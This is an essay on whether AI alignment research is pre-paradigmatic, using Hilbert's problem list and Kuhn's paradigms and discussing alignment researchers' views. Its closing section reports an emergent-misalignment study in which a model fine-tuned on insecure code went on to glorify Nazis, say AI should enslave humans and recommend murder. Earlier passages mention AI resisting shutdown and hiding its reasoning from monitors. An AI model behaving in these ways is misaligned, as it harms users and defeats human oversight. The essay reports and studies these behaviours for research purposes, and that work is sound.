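# Is AI alignment a pre-paradigmatic field, and how should its lists of open problems be written?

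## What Hilbert's list took for granted, and what Kuhn meant by a paradigm

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend. Researchers disagree over whether the term mainly concerns current systems or future ones far more capable than people. They also disagree over how mature the research is. Some call the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its schools do not yet share the theories, methods and model solutions that would settle what counts as a good problem and when one has been solved. Others think empirical machine learning already provides these. This disagreement matters for the lists of open problems that alignment researchers publish, because how one should write an entry depends on how much its readers already agree about.

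The most famous list of this kind is David Hilbert's, which the German mathematician presented to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris in 1900. He had time for only ten problems in the lecture, according to the historian Grattan-Guinness (2000); the published version has twenty-three. His audience already knew what a mathematical problem was and what would count as solving one. It is much less clear whether readers of an alignment list know what counts as a problem or a solution in their field. People usually discuss that question in terms taken from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science who gave "paradigm" its present meaning in 1962.

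### Hilbert's conditions for a good problem

Hilbert began *Mathematical Problems* (1900) by cautioning that it is difficult and often impossible to judge a problem's value in advance, because that value depends on what science eventually gains from it. He still offered some general criteria. A problem should be clear. An old French mathematician had said that a theory should be clear enough to explain to the first man one met on the street, and Hilbert demanded this even more of problems. A problem should also be "difficult in order to entice us, yet not completely inaccessible".

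For Hilbert, one must be able to show that a solution is correct in a finite number of steps, starting from a finite number of hypotheses that are implicit in the statement of the problem and "exactly formulated". The demand for exactness therefore applies first to solutions, and to problems through them. This makes little practical difference in mathematics, because nobody can check a proof if nobody can write down its hypotheses. But it shows that Hilbert relied on a shared test for whether someone had solved a problem.

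The first entry on his list meets the standard well. Georg Cantor counted two collections as the same size if their members can be paired one to one. He conjectured that every infinite collection of real numbers can be paired with either the whole numbers or all the real numbers, so that no size lies between those two. A reader who understands pairing can understand the problem and would know what to look for in a proof.

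Hilbert's remaining condition was solvability in principle. He held that every definite mathematical problem must admit an exact settlement, and he recognised two forms of it: an answer to the question, or a proof that no answer of the desired sort is possible. People had tried for centuries to square the circle and to solve equations of the fifth degree by radicals. Mathematicians eventually proved that neither can be done, and Hilbert counted these proofs as fully satisfactory solutions, "although in another sense than that originally intended". Hence his slogan that in mathematics there is no *ignorabimus*, Latin for "we shall not know". (Cantor's conjecture later tested the slogan. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed between them that the usual axioms of set theory can neither refute nor prove it, which is a settlement of Hilbert's second form only if one reads "impossible" as relative to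 those axioms.)

He acknowledged that this was a conviction that every mathematician shared but none had proved. In 1900 he left open whether it held outside mathematics, though he mentioned an encouraging case from physics. After inventors had long failed to build a perpetual motion machine, physicists asked what must be true of natural forces if no such machine can exist, and arrived at the conservation of energy. Thirty years later, in the radio address that Smith reproduces in *David Hilbert's Radio Address*, Hilbert went further and said that in his opinion there is no *ignorabimus* in natural science either.

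Hilbert's list took for granted that new problems could build on established mathematics, which they could in 1900. In his lecture, he compared a new problem to a young twig, which bears fruit only when someone grafts it carefully onto "the old stem, the established achievements of our mathematical science". His advice for people who are stuck also depends on those achievements. He suggested that they look for the more general standpoint from which their problem is one link in a chain of related problems, find the simpler problems that nobody has properly solved yet, or consider whether their hypotheses are insufficient. Each approach requires a stock of neighbouring problems, many already solved, and some agreement on how they are related.

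### Puzzles, and who guarantees that they have solutions

Kuhn described how a science comes to have such a stem. In his account, several schools first compete over a subject. Then an achievement wins over most of the researchers and becomes the pattern for further work. Kuhn called the work that follows this pattern normal science. Anomalies accumulate, the community enters a crisis, and sometimes a new paradigm replaces the old one.

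The early stage matters most for the word "pre-paradigmatic". Margaret Masterman collected Kuhn's scattered remarks about it in *The Nature of a Paradigm*, her chapter of Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). As Kuhn describes it, researchers gather whatever facts are easy to reach, since all facts seem about equally relevant. Each writer starts again from the foundations. The schools write largely against one another, debate over fundamentals never stops, and they make no progress that everyone would recognise.

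Normal science is the opposite condition. In chapter IV of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) observed that researchers working on its problems rarely aim for major novelty. Often the researcher knows the result beforehand, sometimes in great detail, but is unsure how to reach it. If the result falls outside the expected range, colleagues usually blame the researcher rather than nature. Kuhn called such problems puzzles, and he meant the comparison with jigsaws and crosswords fairly literally.

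For Kuhn, a puzzle need not be important, but it must have a solution. He gave the example of a jigsaw whose pieces are drawn at random from two different boxes, which probably can't be solved and so can't test anyone's skill. He wrote that "the really pressing problems", such as a cure for cancer or the design of a lasting peace, "are often not puzzles at all", largely because they may have no solution. His point was that a problem's urgency gives no reason to expect an answer, not that cancer research is unscientific.

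On Kuhn's account, a community that acquires a paradigm also acquires a criterion for choosing problems that, "while the paradigm is taken for granted, can be ...". For the most part, the community recognises only these problems as scientific and encourages its members to work on them. It rejects others as metaphysics, as another discipline's business, or as too problematic to be worth the time. Kuhn thought this could insulate a community from socially important problems that its members cannot state with the concepts and instruments they have. He also thought that normal science seems to move so fast partly because researchers spend their time on problems they ought to be able to solve if they are clever enough.

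Hilbert's belief that every definite problem can be settled looks like the assurance Kuhn described. Mathematicians could not prove it, but they all relied on it in their work. In a field without that assurance, anyone writing a list of open problems must decide whether to include problems that nobody has grounds to expect an answer to, and these may be the most important ones.

A puzzle must be solvable, but it must also have rules about which solutions are acceptable and which steps may be used to reach them. A child who arranges jigsaw pieces into a different picture from the one on the box has not solved the jigsaw, even if the new picture is better. Kuhn's scientific example is the measurement of optical wavelengths. If someone builds an instrument that attaches numbers to spectral lines, colleagues will not accept that it measures anything until the builder shows from established optical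 theory that those numbers are the ones that enter the theory as wavelengths. His theoretical example is the motion of the moon. Astronomers in the eighteenth century repeatedly failed to derive it from Newton's laws, and some proposed changing the inverse-square law at small distances. In Kuhn's view, that would have defined a new puzzle and left the old one unsolved. Others kept the rules, and in 1750 one of them found out how to apply them successfully.

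As Masterman read Kuhn, an anomaly comes from inside the paradigm. It is an absurdity or an insoluble problem that arises when researchers push the paradigm too far, such as a problem that should have a solution and doesn't. Awkward facts from outside the paradigm are only irritants by comparison. Kuhn wrote in chapter VIII that if anomalies deepen into a crisis, scientists produce more and more versions of the paradigm, and the rules of puzzle-solving loosen until a new paradigm can emerge. He later withdrew the suggestion that a crisis must come before every revolution, and said that one usually does.

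A change of paradigm can also remove a problem from the agenda without anyone solving it. Kuhn's examples include the mechanical explanation of gravity, which was among the most challenging problems for Newton's early followers. By the mid-eighteenth century most scientists had accepted that attraction was innate to matter and dropped the question, which Einstein's work later revived and answered. Able physicists of Maxwell's time commonly worked on designing a mechanical ether to carry light waves, a problem their successors abandoned. Kuhn did not consider such shifts in standards, by themselves, to be either progress or decline. He wrote that two schools that disagree about what counts as a problem and a solution "will inevitably talk through each other", and that they can't use normal science to decide which problems it matters more to have solved. If a problem disappears from a list,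 that is therefore only weak evidence about whether it was a good entry.

### Exemplars, and the correction of 1969

Readers reasonably complained that Kuhn used "paradigm" for too many things. Kuhn reported that a sympathetic critic had counted at least twenty-two uses. In his 1969 postscript to the second edition, he distinguished two senses. The broad sense covers everything that a community of specialists shares and that explains why its members agree so readily: formal laws, favoured models, values such as accuracy of prediction, and solved problems. The narrow sense covers only the solved problems, which he renamed exemplars.

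Students learn from exemplars how to apply a law, which they cannot learn from rules. Physics students all learn $f = ma$, but nobody applies it in that form. For free fall it becomes $mg = m\,\frac{d^2s}{dt^2}$, for a simple pendulum it becomes $mg\sin\theta = -ml\,\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2}$, and for a gyroscope it takes a form in which the original is hard to recognise. Students regularly report that they have read the chapter and understood it perfectly but cannot do the exercises. They succeed when they see that an exercise resembles one they have already done.

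Research works the same way. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to its original height on another, and he learned to see this motion as similar to the swing of a pendulum with its weight concentrated at a point. Christiaan Huygens then treated an extended pendulum as a collection of these point-pendulums. If the bonds between them were released in mid-swing, their common centre of gravity would rise exactly as far as it had fallen, and from this he located the pendulum's centre of oscillation. Daniel Bernoulli saw water flowing from a hole in a tank as similar to Huygens's pendulum, and so worked out the speed of the jet. All three used the same principle, that actual descent equals potential ascent. Kuhn thought that this statement was almost useless to anyone who did not already know the problems.

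In the postscript, Kuhn also revised his idea of a pre-paradigm period, which people who use the term often overlook. He still held that schools compete before a field matures and that their number then falls, ordinarily to one. But he no longer tied this change to the first acquisition of a paradigm, since the members of each early school also share laws, models, values and examples. What changes at maturity is "not the presence of a paradigm but rather its nature". A mature field's paradigm identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to them, and guarantees that a clever enough practitioner will succeed. On this version, a group's common methods and literature are little evidence that its field is mature. One would have to show that the group's shared examples identify problems its members have reason to think they can solve.

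Kuhn wrote that a paradigm primarily governs a group of practitioners, and governs a subject matter only through them. The groups he had in mind typically had about a hundred members, and occasionally far fewer, so one large topic may well contain several. Members of a group need not agree about everything, and how much agreement they need depends on what the group does. Chemists in the first half of the nineteenth century, for example, worked with constant proportions and combining weights while they argued, sometimes vehemently, over whether atoms existed.

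### No paradigm, or too many

Masterman thought that Kuhn had failed to distinguish two superficially similar situations. In what she called non-paradigm science, there is no paradigm, Kuhn's description of warring schools and endless debate over fundamentals fits, and the activity is barely distinguishable from philosophy of the subject. Multiple-paradigm science has too many paradigms, each a technique that defines a sub-field in which researchers solve puzzles, sometimes with advanced technology. She put the psychological, social and information sciences of her day in this second group.

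Such a field still looks unsettled to an outsider, and for good reason. Each sub-field is plainly narrower and more trivial than the subject as people intuitively understand it, and the different techniques yield definitions of the key terms that clash with one another. Argument over fundamentals therefore continues, and "long-run progress (as opposed to local progress) fails to occur". What ends this state, in her account, is a deeper though cruder paradigm, whose arrival makes the shallower ones collapse or attaches them to itself. (She had a third term, dual-paradigm science, for the crisis before a revolution, when two contenders fight for mastery.)

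Masterman's version mostly agrees with Kuhn's correction, since by "multiple" she meant something close to a set of rival schools, each with its own paradigm. They disagree about the earliest stage, which Masterman thought had no paradigm, whereas Kuhn held in 1969 that every scientific community has one of some kind. Her distinction is more useful for compiling a list of problems, because it separates two things one can look for: whether puzzle-solving succeeds anywhere in the field, and whether the local successes add up to an understanding of the subject people set out to study.

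She admitted that the second is hard to establish. She could not tell a promising new research line from the start of a whole new science, except with hindsight, after several lines had converged. She also saw a good deal of premature normal science in the newer sciences, where "fashion-following scientists" imitate one another without examining whether their technique suits the field. This was especially common where computers could give a false impression of efficiency. She offered no remedy except that such lines collapse in the end, "or so one hopes". A field can therefore produce plenty of technically accomplished work on the wrong puzzles.

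### The sixth problem

Hilbert's list contrasts less neatly with unsettled fields than its reputation suggests. His sixth problem called for axioms, on the model of recent work in geometry, for "those physical sciences in which already today mathematics plays an important part", above all probability and mechanics. Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, remark that this, read broadly, covers all of modern mathematical physics. Hilbert did pick out two more concrete tasks, an axiomatic foundation for probability and a mathematical treatment of how the laws of continuous fluids arise from the motion of atoms, but Deng, Hani and Ma describe even the second as a program.

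For probability, the achievement was the formulation itself. Mathematicians had calculated with probabilities for centuries without an agreed statement of what a probability was. Andrey Kolmogorov supplied one in 1933. His axioms treat probability as an assignment of non-negative numbers to events, in which the certain event gets 1 and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. A problem that asks for a precise statement can be called a formulation problem, and Hilbert's list contained at least one. He could include it because he had an exemplar in the axiomatisation of geometry, which gave readers who knew it a fair idea of what success with probability would look like.

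The part about atoms and fluids also lacked a precise question for a long time. Hilbert wanted to get from Newton's laws to fluids through Ludwig Boltzmann's equation, which describes a gas statistically, by the density of particles at each position and velocity. In 1958, Harold Grad's work established the limit in which this equation should hold. In a gas of $N$ hard spheres of diameter $\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions, each sphere sweeps out a tube whose cross-section is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d-1}$, so its collision rate is of order $N\varepsilon^{d-1}$. Grad's condition is that this quantity stays fixed while $N$ grows and $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The share of space the spheres fill then shrinks to zero, so the limit describes a thin gas.

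Oscar Lanford partly answered the question in that form in 1975. He proved that the Boltzmann equation follows from the motion of the spheres, but only for a small fraction of the average time between a particle's collisions. Deriving the fluid equations requires far longer times, because fluid behaviour appears when collisions become very frequent. In *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics* (2024), Deng, Hani and Ma extended the derivation to hold for as long as the Boltzmann equation has a suitably regular solution. Their 2025 paper carries this result over to a periodic box and combines it with existing work on the second step, from Boltzmann to fluids. This yields the compressible Euler and incompressible Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations, and on that basis they claim to have completed Hilbert's program.

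Bodineau, Gallagher and two colleagues, who have worked on the same problem for years, are more reserved. In *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (2026), they call the 2024 result a crucial advance, but note that the 2025 result, which they still cite as a preprint, needs strong regularity assumptions that are known to fail when a compressible fluid forms shocks. They say that going directly from particles to fluids without assuming low density, as real fluids would require, is far from understood. They also say that the thin-gas limit remains "fully open" for particles whose forces extend to any distance, which is the physically more relevant case.

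## The case that alignment still lacks a paradigm

People who say that alignment has no paradigm usually mean that the field has not yet worked out which questions to ask. They worry mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI systems at least as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. They argue that researchers can tell they are getting closer to a goal only if they know what reaching it would involve. Alignment researchers don't know this for AGI, because they cannot yet say precisely what an agent is, what it means for a system to pursue something, or what human values are. They can measure substitutes for this goal in present systems, but they have no good reason to expect these to track the real goal in later ones, and no agreed way to check. On this view, the main work is to find the right questions, and anyone who publishes a list of open problems is claiming to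 have done part of that work.

### Frames that may not carry over

John Wentworth, an independent researcher on alignment and the theory of agency, calls this condition "fundamental confusion", which *The Plan* (2021) explains as a lack of the right frames. Researchers do not know which questions matter most, which approximations work, what they can safely ignore, or how to split the problem into parts. They can always make up answers, and some of these work locally, but Wentworth thought there were strong arguments that most would not generalise. An approximation may hold for one class of neural networks but fail for the next architecture, and it probably won't describe a bacterium, which Wentworth wants a theory of agency to cover. Researchers may also know several ways for alignment to fail without knowing which will resolve without intervention. He contrasted this with putting a satellite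 into orbit, where engineers know the main subproblems and the usual approximations, and are fairly confident that both will suit the next mission.

Without such frames, Wentworth argued, iterative engineering does not help much. People can invent a measure of alignment and improve their systems' scores on it, but he doubted that this would bring anyone closer to an aligned AGI, just as making gliders fly farther does not get anyone to the moon. He did want engineering that tests a theory, and pointed out that failed attempts to build amplifiers led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors. He hoped for a "thermometer of abstraction", a standard tool for measuring whether a trained network has a concept of, say, a tree.

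The glider comparison assumes some of what it is meant to prove. Physics shows that gliders cannot reach the moon, but nobody has a theory of alignment that would show whether current measures are more like gliders or small rockets, and Wentworth himself starts from that premise. His argument therefore gives a reason to doubt the measures, but much less reason to be confident that they will fail.

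Wentworth listed questions that, in his view, nobody has framed in a way that generalises. Is an *E. coli* bacterium an agent, and does it have goals? What kind of mathematical object are human values? If two agents have completely different pictures of the world, how can anyone tell whether one is trying to help the other? What objective did a trained network learn, and how does it differ from the one its designers trained it on? Most of these are formulation problems, because stating precisely what "agent" or "help" means would be a large part of the answer.

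Wentworth also firmly believed that the place to start was abstraction, which he thought was a bottleneck for many of the other questions, including ones he had not thought of yet. This is in slight tension with the claim that researchers do not know which questions matter most. I think the charitable reading is that he had a candidate answer but no way to make others accept it. He said he did not expect his route to look plausible to other people yet.

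Wentworth's career advice fits this reading. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) tells newcomers that finding the right frames is "a central part of the job", because alignment largely concerns a problem that has not happened yet, in technology that nobody has invented. It compares the field with optics before Newton, one of Kuhn's examples, and concludes that researchers must spend a lot of effort explaining why they chose their problems and tools. It then recommends that newcomers answer two questions associated with the mathematician Richard Hamming: what are the most important problems in your field, and how are you going to solve them? Wentworth thought clear answers would probably be enough to get most applicants funded. His advice amounts to asking each newcomer to write a short list of problems and defend it. A list can still be useful in such a field,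 but its author has to argue for the choice of problems, which Hilbert mostly did not have to do.

Wentworth predicted in 2021 that alignment would go from "basically-preparadigmatic" to "basically-paradigmatic" in about five years, or at least that he would have a workable paradigm himself, even if no one else adopted it. In 2026, roughly the last year of that period, people are still disputing who counts as working on alignment.

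### Deconfusion

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of highly capable AI, had earlier made removing confusion its official aim. Nate Soares (2018) called this work deconfusion in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, and described it as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

His example was infinity. At ten he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. He thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused, though they were far better at mathematics than he was. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. Hilbert's list depended on the same work. Hilbert could put Cantor's conjecture first in 1900 because Cantor had already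 defined what it means for two infinite collections to have the same size.

Soares thought that researchers did not have concepts of this quality for AI. If someone pressed him on what he meant by "optimization" or by "aiming" a system at a task, he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense. One of his examples was AlphaGo, which reasons about a Go board and not about the world. This seems to be one reason why nobody needs to fear that it will take over, and some difficulties in alignment apparently arise only when a system reasons about the real world. But it is hard to say what reasoning about the real world means. It can't require that the true laws of physics be among the possibilities the system considers, because ancient humans reasoned well without any idea that such laws existed. Perhaps the system must contain a small representation of reality, but then one has to explain why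 a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as one and a chessboard does not. Soares suspected that all these questions were confused. He wrote, "Precisely naming a problem is half the battle", and he did not think that anyone could yet name this one.

Soares used evolution to argue that building AI first would not necessarily lead developers to the missing concepts later. Human intelligence evolved without anyone understanding the process. Evolution selected for genes that spread, but it produced people who pursue things that merely correlated with spreading genes, such as sweet food, and who also use birth control. AI developers who rely on heavy optimisation could likewise reach AGI without understanding it, and find that its goals differ from the ones they trained it for.

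The history in Soares's post supports a weaker conclusion. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena using intuitions that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Archimedes did useful work in what we now call calculus long before anyone formalised it. Soares used these cases to show that a field builds quickly once its members can communicate their concepts accurately. That seems right, but in both cases a good deal of discovery came before the formal concepts, and Maxwell needed Faraday's results to work from. If alignment has to formalise its concepts first, that is because experimenting with very powerful systems is dangerous, and a reader who doubts that danger will find the historical cases much less persuasive.

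It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether MIRI had become less confused. Soares admitted that, for the moment, people had to judge this mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. He counted early statements of subproblems among MIRI's contributions, including the problem of corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. Kolmogorov's axioms are a precedent for treating a good statement as an achievement, but mathematicians could check them against a long record of successful calculation, and alignment has no comparable body of accepted results.

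Wentworth largely shared Soares's diagnosis but thought MIRI had been asking slightly the wrong questions. His main example was MIRI's work on "tiling agents", agents that make copies of themselves. To Wentworth, this looked like a baseline model for evolution. One could allow small copying errors, work out what should follow, and compare the result with how evolution behaves. MIRI had instead framed the problem in terms of proof systems that prove things about their successors, which suits little besides an AI that must keep its guarantees when it modifies itself. Both sides thought the field was confused, and they used the same name for a problem but disagreed about what it was. Such disagreement makes formulating the problem the main work, because no result about proof systems would have answered Wentworth's question.

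### Placing a result without knowing its author

Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, described a more easily observed symptom in 2021. When he read a new post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of alignment, he could usually work out how it fitted into the field only by using its author and a few keywords to identify the school it came from. In complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, readers can place a paper without knowing who wrote it. A paper there usually contains one of a few types of result: a new algorithm, a lower bound on the resources a problem requires, or a proof that a problem is among the hardest in its class. Anyone with basic training knows how each type helps define the classes and separate them from one another.

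Shimi concluded that complexity theory has a paradigm and alignment does not. The evidence fits equally well with alignment having too many paradigms, in roughly Masterman's sense. If each school has its own assumptions and standards, a reader can learn a lot from its name. The comparison therefore shows that alignment researchers lack common methods and assumptions, but some schools may still be able to state a clear question.

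As a remedy, Shimi proposed a way to sort the research. He reduced alignment to the instruction "Make AIs well-behaved", in which both terms are placeholders, "AIs" for the systems people will build and "well-behaved" for what people want from them. Research on what "AIs" refers to resembles natural science, because it studies something people are really building. Research on what "well-behaved" means is closer to theoretical computer science, because it studies a philosophical idea more or less formally. In the remaining research, people take a particular definition of each term and try to solve the resulting problem. Shimi also separated defining a term from working out what the definition implies, since nobody sees all the consequences of a definition at once.

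Shimi argued that every proposed solution already assumes some version of both definitions, and that authors should state their assumptions. He did not ask people to finish the definitions before attempting solutions. A single paper can also fit more than one of his categories. MIRI's work on logical induction, for example, first set a standard for how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not proved, then gave an algorithm that meets it. Shimi conceded that some research fits none of his categories, mainly citing Wentworth's work on abstraction.

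Shimi also thought that the field should not adopt a single paradigm soon, and he considered two ways it might try. The first was to organise itself around one fundamental idea, such as agency, in the hope that fully understanding agents would make alignment easy. Even if it would, he argued, a field's first paradigm usually cannot handle the questions that later ones treat as fundamental, and moving from one paradigm to the next takes decades at best. If AGI may come sooner, researchers shouldn't rely on that approach alone. The second was to fix what "AIs" and "well-behaved" mean and require everyone to work within those definitions. This would give researchers a well-defined problem immediately, but nobody yet had grounds to choose the definitions, especially for "well-behaved", and work to improve them would no longer count as progress.

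Daniel Kokotajlo replied that Shimi's framework was itself an attempt to make alignment paradigmatic. He argued that paradigms come in degrees and can contain smaller ones, so a structure that gives each smaller paradigm a place is a loose paradigm for the whole field. He meant this kindly and called it a fairly safe first step. Shimi basically agreed, and said his last rewrite was meant to hint at this. Kokotajlo also worried that Shimi wasn't telling anyone to do anything differently. He named several bodies of work, including MIRI's, that their writers might hope would become the dominant paradigm, and asked whether people should stop writing such things. Shimi answered that one should split each into its account of "AIs" and its account of "well-behaved", which would show where they really conflict.

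I find that answer persuasive for anyone compiling a list. If two entries contradict each other because they are based on different expectations about what kind of AI system will be built, the list can include both and state the expectation next to each. Shimi's warning therefore applies mainly to lists that adopt one school's definitions without saying so.

### Rival predictions about systems nobody can test

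Scientists often settle disputes between frameworks without planning to. Classical and quantum physics gave different predictions for how hot bodies radiate and how light knocks electrons out of metal, and measurements ruled out the classical account in that domain. Alignment researchers may not be able to rely on this process, because their approaches differ mainly in what they imply about AGI, such as whether an AGI will resist being turned off by default, or whether people will still be able to interpret a system that surpasses them. Nobody can run the deciding experiment without an AGI. Some researchers add that the first attempt with a real AGI may have to succeed, in which case the evidence would come too late to choose between approaches.

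A lot then depends on how much people can learn from weaker systems. At one extreme is the view that a method that aligns those systems will also align AGI, which would make alignment an ordinary science. At the other is the view that people can learn nothing about AGI from success with weaker systems. Most researchers fall somewhere in between, but even with moderate differences, two people can watch the same method succeed on the same model, and one may conclude that the problem is solved while the other thinks they have learned almost nothing.

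More work within an approach does not remove this kind of disagreement. A group that builds better tools for finding deception inside neural networks may still not know whether those tools would work on a system capable enough to hide its reasoning deliberately. Similarly, a theorist may prove how agents behave in an idealised environment without showing that real environments are similar enough for the theorem to matter. An alignment researcher who cannot test the final product has to examine such assumptions directly, whereas an engineer can leave assumptions vague if the bridge stands up.

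By its own logic, this argument weakens as AI systems approach the capabilities people worry about, since it would be increasingly surprising if evidence from the latest systems did not apply at all to the next ones. The argument also doesn't require researchers to be confused about the question. Two researchers could agree that they want an AGI that will not resist shutdown, and still disagree about whether an experiment on a weaker model supports a given method. Rewording the question would not help them, because they lack a common standard of evidence. An entry in a list of open problems should therefore state which observations would count as evidence and why they should carry over to more capable systems.

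### Five questions, and a reply that none is necessary

Cameron Berg's *Paradigm-building: The hierarchical question framework* proposes five questions to guide the whole field, a step that is premature according to this argument. The questions are what learning architecture AGI will use, what the most likely bad outcomes of that architecture are, how people could control the system to minimise those outcomes, how those controls would be implemented, and how long is left before AGI arrives. Berg claims that anyone who wants to minimise the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI has to answer all five.

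Wentworth replied in the comments that "zero of these questions need to be answered". He wanted a theory of agents that resembles thermodynamics, which sets limits on every heat engine, whatever its design. He estimated that a new architecture arrived about every five years and would probably make work tied to the previous one obsolete. He therefore thought the question about architecture was unnecessary and possibly harmful as a guide. He objected to listing likely bad outcomes because he most feared the failures nobody has imagined. He thought it better to work out what one wants and find a strategy that systematically achieves it. He considered the question about implementation the closest to necessary, though he expected implementation to be fairly easy once anyone knew what to implement. Timelines made almost no difference to his plans.

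Berg was unconvinced, arguing that different kinds of AGI might need different controls even if they share the same dangers. Similarly, some training methods work on every breed of dog, but Afghan hounds reportedly need more training than golden retrievers. Berg also thought it almost tautological that people who want to prevent AGI from doing bad things must think about what AGI is and which bad things it might do. Wentworth answered that Berg had claimed the questions were necessary, not just useful, and so had to show that no approach could succeed without them.

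Some of this quarrel is about the word "necessary", and Berg could have avoided that part by claiming less, since an open problem can be well worth solving even if there is a way around it. But they would still disagree, because Wentworth thought that attention to architectures would lead researchers away from the problem, while Berg thought that it was part of the problem. No answer to Berg's first question would settle this. One exchange between two people is only a small piece of evidence, but it shows fairly clearly what it looks like when researchers disagree about what the question is.

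Wentworth suggested finding the questions that the whole field needs by looking at many different approaches, noting which questions are crucial to all of them, and then, for each one, trying to invent an approach that avoids it. He credited Berg with seeing that a paradigm needs such questions, because their necessity is what lets it cover the work of many different people. Another commenter, who was comfortable with Berg's list, thought Wentworth was relying on a speculative assumption of his own, that solving alignment will first require a complete scientific and philosophical revolution. The commenter said that this assumption also defines a school in Kuhn's sense, and that a different school prefers to combine existing paradigms from other disciplines.

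### What the word has to mean

One participant in a discussion on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, said that most people who call alignment pre-paradigmatic do not seem to have read Kuhn or appear to share a precise definition of the word. This is one person's impression, but the arguments above do rely on different meanings of the word. Wentworth's argument requires the early condition that Kuhn described in 1962, in which each writer starts again from the foundations. Shimi's requires only that no assumptions are common to the whole field. The argument about untestable systems requires a lack of agreed standards for accepting a solution. Soares's argument does not depend on Kuhn, since it would hold even if every researcher used the same concepts, provided those concepts were confused.

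Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations (the theory of what agents, goals and reasoning are), gives a milder version in its short definition, *Pre-paradigmatic*. It says that researchers generally agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems for which they want a paradigm, but have no generally agreed concepts, theories or methods. Dovetail therefore describes many of its research problems as deconfusion or as the search for a definition. This version is easier than Wentworth's to reconcile with publishing a list of open problems, because people who recognise the same phenomena can at least agree on what a definition has to capture.

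A commenter on *Hashing out long-standing disagreements seems low-value to me* took "pre-paradigmatic" to mean that the field has not yet settled its standards for good work, and inferred that researchers will almost certainly throw out more than 80 per cent of what they have produced. The number seems to be a guess. Throwing out work also doesn't distinguish young fields from mature ones very well, since physicists abandoned a great deal of work on the mechanical ether even though they had a paradigm.

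An alignment researcher who commented on *Paradigm-building from first principles: Effective altruism, AGI, and alignment* reported seeing the claim that the field is pre-paradigmatic almost only on forums connected with the rationalist community and with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that funds much of this research. The commenter suspected that the claim reveals more about effective altruism than about alignment. Some of the movement's funders have said they want to support pre-paradigmatic research, which gives the people they fund a reason never to leave that stage and spares them from reading others' work or considering the policies it might imply. The commenter offered this as a working thesis, with no data on who gets funded for what. Even if funding does reward researchers for calling the field pre-paradigmatic, they can still be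 right.

The same commenter argued more convincingly that MIRI's research has a paradigm inside the community that values it, even if machine learning researchers elsewhere do not recognise it. This agrees with Kuhn's revised view of 1969, on which early schools have paradigms too, so "pre-paradigmatic" is not quite the right word for what Wentworth and Soares describe. They could accept the correction and say that alignment has several paradigms, none of which gives researchers good reason to think that the most important problems are solvable puzzles. The commenter also agreed that research on interpreting neural networks and on biased training data is paradigmatic in a wider sense, because the much larger community of machine learning researchers supports it.

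## The case that empirical machine learning already supplies one

People who think that alignment already has working standards point to the larger machine learning community. Most alignment researchers study the same neural networks as other machine learning researchers, with much the same methods. They take a trained model, change one thing about its training or inputs, measure how it behaves, and compare it with a model without that change. They publish at the same conferences, and newcomers learn by repeating well-known experiments. On this view, only theoretical work, at most, lacks the right frames, and nearly all other alignment research is already normal science.

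Shared methods alone do not show that empirical machine learning gives alignment a paradigm. Kuhn's 1969 standard also requires shared examples that identify problems researchers have reason to think they can solve. Research on emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow bad habit starts to behave badly in general, is a good place to look for such examples. This research began in 2025 with a single experiment by a team that soon published a list of open problems. Many people have worked on those problems since.

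### An experiment that others could copy

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in February 2025. They fine-tuned several language models, training the finished models a little further on a small, specialised dataset of about 6,000 examples. In each example, an assistant answers a programming request with code that contains a security hole and does not tell the user about it. Afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-4o also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. According to *AI Safety Research Highlights of 2025* (2025), a review by the advocacy group ARI, the model glorified Nazis, asserted that AI should enslave humans, and recommended murder as a solution to marital problems. It gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the team had selected beforehand.

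The team also ran controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code when the requests presented it as educational. The second control shows that the security holes alone do not cause the misalignment, and suggests that a model has to learn to give people insecure code they did not ask for.

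Two of the researchers then wrote *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, which collects ideas from the whole team. The post sorts them into six groups: training data, the training process, in-context learning (putting examples in the prompt without retraining the model), evaluation, mechanistic interpretability, and narrow training that changes behaviour broadly without making it worse. Many entries describe an experiment that a reader could start the same week. For example, a reader could test how the results change with the ratio of insecure to secure code in the dataset, what happens if the code has errors unrelated to security, or whether a model trained on misaligned answers to the eight questions begins to write insecure code. The team's code was public, and a training run on GPT-4o cost about $32.

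These entries fit Kuhn's description of puzzles well. The first asks for new datasets that produce the effect. The team already had two and wrote, "Certainly we can find more," which is the assurance of a solution that Kuhn describes. The entry also sets a rule that a new dataset must not mention being evil, because the misbehaviour might then have a simpler explanation. Training a model on villains' speeches, for example, would probably misalign it but would not solve this puzzle.

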